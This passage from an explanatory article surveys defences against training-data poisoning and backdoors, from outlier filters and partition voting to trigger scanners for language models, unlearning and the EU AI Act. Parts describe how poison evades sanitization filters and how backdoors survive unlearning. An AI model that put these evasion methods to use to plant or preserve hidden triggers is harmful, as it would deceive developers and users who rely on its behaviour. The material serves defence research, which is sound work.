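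A shop can also limit how much any one person contributes. In the word-counting classifier, a kettle had ten honest positive reviews and ten honest negative ones, and 50 false reviews raised its odds of a positive label by a factor of 5.5. If the shop trained on only one review per account for each product, the manufacturer would need 50 accounts. If it also used no more than 20 reviews of any product from accounts less than a month old, the factor would drop to 31/11, or about 2.8. The shop would then ignore some honest new customers, and an attacker could get around the second limit by waiting for the accounts to age.

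Limits per website don't stop someone who leaves one comment on each of thousands of sites. Developers could instead remove comments from pages or store each one as a separate document. Graf and colleagues found comments by searching each page's code for signs of common commenting software, and developers could do the same. A comment stored separately would have to pass the quality filters on its own, and one of 37 words might well be too short. But discarding everything written by the public would also discard discussion forums and question-and-answer sites, which contain a lot of useful text.

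### Filters that look for outliers

Many developers remove unusual examples before training, on the theory that poisoned data must differ from clean data to have any effect. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to get past five automatic filters of this kind.

| What the filter removes | How the attack gets past it |
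|---|---|
| Examples far from the average of their class | The attacker keeps every sample just inside the limit |
| Examples far from that average along the line joining the two classes | The same |
| Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The poison pulls the model towards itself, so the model fits it well |
| Examples that don't follow the data's main patterns of variation | Many similar samples become a main pattern |
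| Examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away | The attacker puts more than five samples in the same place |

The spam classifier with one threshold shows the difference between these filters. The attacker added ten messages with a count of 20, labelled "negative". The filter based on neighbours would keep them, because each has nine others in the same place, while a filter based on distance from the average would remove them. But if the distance filter kept every "negative" message with a count up to 6, the attacker could add ten at 6 and still move the threshold from 5 to 5.18. The messages at 20 moved it to 5.82. The smaller shift is a minor nuisance when the classifier has only one feature, but a classifier that uses thousands of words gives the attacker thousands of features to exploit in this way.

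Koh and colleagues set each filter to discard 5% of each class, which is more than the poison they added. With 3% poison, they still raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24%. The error rate rose from 12% to 29% on the film reviews that Steinhardt and colleagues had attacked a year earlier. They ran every attack against each filter separately and counted only the smallest increase in error. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters, so filtering stops attackers who haven't planned for it.

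The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The classifiers were simple linear ones. Nobody read the poisoned samples, though a person might have found some of them odd. Images were harder to attack than text. One version of the attack raised the error rate on pictures of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but hardly affected a classifier of handwritten digits.

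Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for complexity, another possible defense, can make poisoning more harmful even though it reduces the influence of any single example. A model that is too simple to treat the poison as an exception has to move its whole boundary to fit it.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a problem common to all such filters. A strict filter removes so much clean data that the model gets worse, while a lenient one leaves enough poison for the attack to work. Wallace and colleagues met the same trade-off when they tried to detect poisoned film reviews by their awkward wording. A developer who doesn't know how much poison there is can't tell how strict to make the filter.

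### Voting among a thousand models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method with a mathematical guarantee. The developer splits the training data into, say, 1,000 parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding an example doesn't move any others and changes the training data of only one model. The method also fixes the order of the examples and the random starting weights, so the other 999 models come out exactly as before.

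Suppose 700 models call a sign a stop sign and 300 call it a speed limit. Each poisoned sample can at worst turn one vote from "stop" to "speed limit". After $p$ such samples, the vote is at least $700-p$ to at most $300+p$, so "stop" still wins if

$$700-p>300+p$$

which means that it survives any 199 added samples, however cleverly the attacker designed them. Altering an existing sample counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in different parts, so the same vote survives any 99 alterations. Even a unanimous vote can't survive more poisoned samples than half the number of parts.

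The guarantee also covers removing samples. If a developer sees a 700 to 300 vote and believes that fewer than 200 samples are poisoned additions, they can conclude that removing them all wouldn't change the answer.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table gives the accuracy of the vote on clean data and the number of samples that can be added or removed with the vote guaranteed to stay the same for at least half of the test pictures. The training time is for all the models together on a single graphics processor.

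| Pictures | Parts | Accuracy | Samples survived | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (50,000) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (50,000) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (50,000) | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |
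| German traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 50 photographs and is right only 23% of the time, compared with over 90% for a single ordinary network trained on the whole dataset. Using more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, but the weaker models split their votes more evenly, which can shrink the actual guarantee. On traffic signs, the guarantee fell from 20 samples to 4 when the number of parts doubled. The developer also has to run every model to get a single answer.

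If the attacker can change only labels, the method loses much less accuracy, because all the models can learn what pictures look like from the whole unlabelled collection and use their own part only for the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and at least half of the test pictures were safe from any 392 false labels. With 400 parts, it was 95.8% accurate on traffic signs, and at least half of the test pictures were safe from any 176 false labels. This version would suit a company that takes its own photographs and sends them out for labelling.

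### Why percentages are the wrong measure for web text

Levine and Feizi note that several earlier guarantees, including one by Steinhardt and colleagues, cover a model's average accuracy rather than its answer to any particular input. Such a guarantee usually limits how much the average error can rise if the poison rate stays below some percentage. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens. At that rate, a guarantee about averages could hold even while the backdoor worked, because hardly any ordinary text contains the trigger.

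Percentages also make filtering look easier than it is. In a training set of a billion documents, a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand will flag about a million clean documents along with, at best, the 250 poisoned ones.

The protection from voting depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their percentage, so a larger collection doesn't weaken it. But to withstand 250 poisoned documents, the developer would have to split the collection into at least 501 parts, and the models trained on them would have to vote unanimously. Split 501 ways, that model's 260 billion tokens would leave about 520 million for each part. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, a fifth the size of the smallest GPT-2. The developer would have 501 tiny models instead of one large one, and would still need a way for them to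 vote on a paragraph of generated text.

### Examples that stand out inside the model

A developer can also train a model on suspect data and then use the model to look for the poisoned examples. A method called spectral signatures does this for backdoors in classifiers. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups this method with defences used before training because its purpose is to clean the data, but the method needs features from a trained model.

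Suppose a backdoored model trained on 5,000 pictures labelled "speed limit", of which 100 are really stop signs with a yellow sticker. The model has learned a feature that detects the sticker, so in the space of its features those 100 lie some distance $d$ away from the rest. If ordinary pictures have a variance of 1 in every direction, the variance in the direction of the sticker is

$$1+q(1-q)d^2$$

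where $q$ is the poisoned share of that label's pictures. With $q=0.02$ and $d=10$, the variance is 2.96, well above any other direction. The developer finds the direction of greatest variance, removes the pictures that lie farthest out along it, and trains again.

With only five stickered pictures, $q$ is 0.001 and the variance is 1.1, which chance variation would hide. The method therefore works only when a fair amount of the data under one label is poisoned. Pretraining text has no labels to sort by, and 250 documents among millions would be far too small a share to detect.

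### Searching a model for its trigger

People who download a finished model usually have no training data to inspect. Reese and colleagues describe two ways to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Weight analysis checks the parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast, but works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. An inspector of a sign classifier might take each label in turn and search for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every picture. If a small yellow square is enough for "speed limit" while every other label takes a drastic change, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computation than weight analysis, but it was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests.

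An unpoisoned model can fail the same test. If nearly every cow in the training data stood on grass, a patch of grass may be enough for the model to label an image "cow". Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans". Attackers can exploit them too, so a developer would want to fix them, but finding one doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data.

Language models are much harder to search because they have no short list of labels and an enormous number of possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows over 30 billion trillion five-token sequences. Reese and colleagues, whose programme ended before the latest models appeared, call language models an unsolved security problem.

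A few days later, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) described a scanner built at Microsoft that avoids most of that search. It relies on the poisoned model having memorised some of its poisoned training data. The scanner gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, then has it generate text under 510 different settings for how it picks words. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in this output, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

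The method tests each fragment by putting it in front of ordinary requests and checking for three signs of a real trigger. The request's tokens draw very little on the trigger, as measured by the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. The model's choice of next word becomes less varied, and its output differs sharply from what it writes without the fragment. The fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

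AI News reports that the scanner found 36 of the 41 models (about 88%) that had a backdoor producing one fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It recovered a working trigger for most of the backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

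All these backdoors came from fine-tuning, where the model trains on a small dataset and memorises it easily. The scanner may do worse on a backdoor from pretraining, or one whose trigger is an idea rather than a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered only that first step, with a single setting and short outputs, but it casts doubt on whether a poisoned model's output will reliably reveal its backdoor.

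If an inspector can only query the model, the search depends more on luck. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding each answer back to the model as its next input. Across six poisoned models, this set off the backdoor in 2.16% of tries, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. In one of the six models, neither method set off the backdoor.

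Inspectors who have a model's weights can check them for signs of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed the parameters of small language models. The first version of its method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The researchers had set the threshold for flagging a model using models that were all trained in the same way. After they rescaled the parameter changes to a standard size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test. The method detects a backdoor more easily than it identifies the trigger, and for one family of models the threshold is based on a single clean example.

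| Study | What the inspector needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed-sentence backdoors | The model's files | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Only access to ask questions | 2.16% of tries, and nothing in one of six models | 2 in 1,185 tries (0.17%) |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, corrected version | The weights, and clean models to compare | Every backdoored model in one test | 0 of 6 clean models |

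Even a false-alarm rate of 0.17% per try would give at least one false alarm on about 29% of clean models over 200 tries, if the errors are independent. When backdoors are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would find 88 of the 100 with backdoors and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. Someone would have to check each alarm, for example by testing whether the suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour.

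### From a wrong answer back to its causes

Sometimes a developer has seen a suspicious answer but has not found a trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace such an answer to the training examples that caused it. They reason that if an attacker adds only a few samples, each must have an unusually strong influence on the targeted answer, whereas most ordinary answers depend weakly on many examples.

An existing method saves snapshots of the model during training and estimates the influence of example $i$ as

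$$\sum_t \eta_t\; g_i^{(t)}\cdot g^{(t)}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step at snapshot $t$, $g_i^{(t)}$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $g^{(t)}$ is the gradient of the loss on the suspicious answer. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the example made that answer more likely.

Hammoudeh and Lowd noticed that estimating influence from the dot product of gradients underrates examples the model has already learned well, because their loss is low and their gradients are short. Suppose the suspicious answer has the gradient (4, 3), a poisoned sample has (0.04, 0.03) and an honest one has (3, −1). The dot product with the suspicious answer's gradient is 0.25 for the poisoned sample and 9 for the honest one, so the honest one looks far more influential. Dividing each gradient by its length first gives 1 for the poisoned sample and 0.57 for the honest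 one, which reverses the order. Geiping and colleagues' attack is designed to maximize this same cosine, so the more closely its samples' gradients match the target's, the more clearly those samples should stand out.

In tests on images, speech and text, the corrected method often found all the poisoned samples without flagging any clean ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested it against an attacker who designed the poison to evade it. For a backdoor, finding one target was enough to disable the attack on almost all the others, because the same poisoned samples were responsible.

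To trace the poison, the developer needs the training data, the saved snapshots and a list of suspicious answers that includes a real target. If nobody has used the trigger yet, there may be nothing to trace. For each snapshot, computing a gradient for every example takes roughly as much work as another pass through the data. A shop could do that for its reviews, but a company with trillions of tokens would need to narrow the search first.

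### Starting again from clean data

The most thorough repair is to delete the poisoned data and retrain the model from scratch. A backup of the data or of an earlier model saves work only if someone knows when the data was still clean. Suppose a shop finds false reviews in its training data but knows only that they arrived before September. It can't tell which backup to restore. Provenance records might give it the date.

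Retraining also fails if some of the poison remains. In tests described in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data. Identifying 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining without them was not enough to remove the damage. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, likewise warn that unidentified poison puts the trigger back into the new model.

How much of the poison a developer has to find and remove depends on how much more the attacker planted than the attack needed. If the attack needed 250 documents and the attacker planted 300, removing a fifth of them might be enough to stop it. If the attacker planted 5,000, removing 90% would still leave 500.

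Retraining adds almost no cost for an organization that already trains a new classifier every month. But retraining a large language model can take months of work and a great deal of money, so researchers have looked for cheaper alternatives.

### More clean training, or unlearning

One option that takes less computation is to keep training the poisoned model on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this weakened their backdoors, though sometimes slowly. Another is machine unlearning, which covers methods meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy laws that let people demand that their data be deleted.

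Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods, including further training on the clean data. They made the task easy by giving each method an exact list of the poisoned samples. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier with CIFAR-10 and on a GPT-2 model of 355 million parameters with film reviews.

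No method removed every kind of poison, but further training on clean data worked well against general damage. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures, 2.5% of the data, cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further clean training raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a fully retrained model. But it usually failed to remove targeted attacks, even though the model's overall accuracy looked normal. Another method, which reverses the training steps that the poison caused, helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. When the researchers used it against general damage, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

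The researchers also showed that membership inference, the usual test of unlearning, can mislead. Most of the unlearning methods passed it. The researchers then added faint random noise to some training pictures and kept a record of it. The noise did no harm, but it left a slight, measurable trace in models trained on it, and that trace remained after unlearning.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures, which they checked on simple linear models. Poison moves a model's parameters much farther than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves them in a direction nearly at right angles to the effect of clean data, so clean training does little to reverse the change. This fits the earlier explanation of why clean text doesn't weaken a trigger it doesn't contain.

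### Later attempts to unlearn poison

Newer work has made some progress, mostly against simple backdoors. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that weakening the parameters most important to the poisoned samples removed a BadNets-style backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the same method, which failed to remove the poison even when all of it had been identified. The difference is probably due to the attacks. BadNets stamps the same mark on every sample, so a few samples are enough to identify the parameters that respond to it, while gradient matching spreads its effect over many pictures that have nothing obvious in common.

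Schoepf and Foster improved this method for cases where the developer has found only part of the poison, and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as quickly getting worse when the developer has found less than 80% of the poison. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success against poison varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

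*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) is more optimistic. The researchers briefly train the backdoored model on examples that contain the trigger, record how the parameters change, and subtract that change from the original model. This removes the backdoor and preserves the model's other abilities if the backdoor and those abilities occupy separate directions in the parameters. They also consider a developer who doesn't know the trigger and has only a few clean examples.

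Unlearning can also appear to work when it hasn't. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) examines gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poisoned samples instead of lowering it. Suppose a backdoored classifier reads a review containing the trigger and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, "negative" 0.08 and "neutral" 0.02. One step of gradient ascent changes the scores behind those probabilities in the proportions −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02. This moves the prediction away from "positive" and mostly towards "negative", whatever the review says. Repeated often enough, it can leave a classifier that labels every review containing the trigger as negative. The original attack then has a success rate of zero, even though the trigger still controls the label.

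Chapagain and colleagues train a model on pairs of texts that differ only in whether they contain the trigger, and penalise any difference between its two answers. They report less shifting than with earlier methods on several datasets and models. The method requires a known or reconstructed trigger, and they say it doesn't formally guarantee removal.

None of this overturns Pawelczyk and colleagues' main finding. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, cites that finding as evidence that a model can stop repeating certain data and still behave as the data taught it to. Reese and colleagues also consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. A developer who can't retrain can still filter the model's inputs, for instance by deleting words that make a sentence read much less naturally. This catches nonsense triggers but misses ones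 that read naturally, such as the title of a film.

### Who has the advantage?

An attacker usually can't change the poison once it is in a dataset, but the developer can still choose the filters, model design and random starting weights, and can search the stored data again whenever someone invents a better method. Even changing the model design can spoil an attack, because poison designed for one image network often fails on another.

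*Pick your Poison* (2023) adds that attackers face a trade-off, because making poison harder to remove also makes it easier to detect. Using a small set of trusted images, equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 or 2.5% of ImageNet, the researchers stopped every attack they tested and lost at most 2% of accuracy. They considered attackers who can directly change a model's parameters more dangerous than those who can only supply data.

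The developer has to search everything and can't know when the search is complete, while an attacker needs only one open route and can try again the next time the developer collects data. Even when attackers have to act first, they may have a good idea of which defenses the developer will use. Koh and colleagues' attacks succeeded because they were planned around five well-known types of filter that anyone can read about.

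How well a developer can defend against poisoning probably depends on how much it knows about its data. A shop that knows its contributors, keeps a few thousand reviews it trusts and retrains every month is in a strong position. The developer of a language model trained on billions of anonymous pages is much more exposed, because a trusted sample of ordinary text reveals nothing about an unknown trigger, and retraining is expensive. It does have the advantage that the attacker can't tell in advance whether his poison will get into the training set or survive later training.

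### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these precautions a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that try to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning).

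These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 sets no maximum poison rate and requires no specific test. Unless technical standards fill in the details, a provider will have to show that its own precautions suited the risk.
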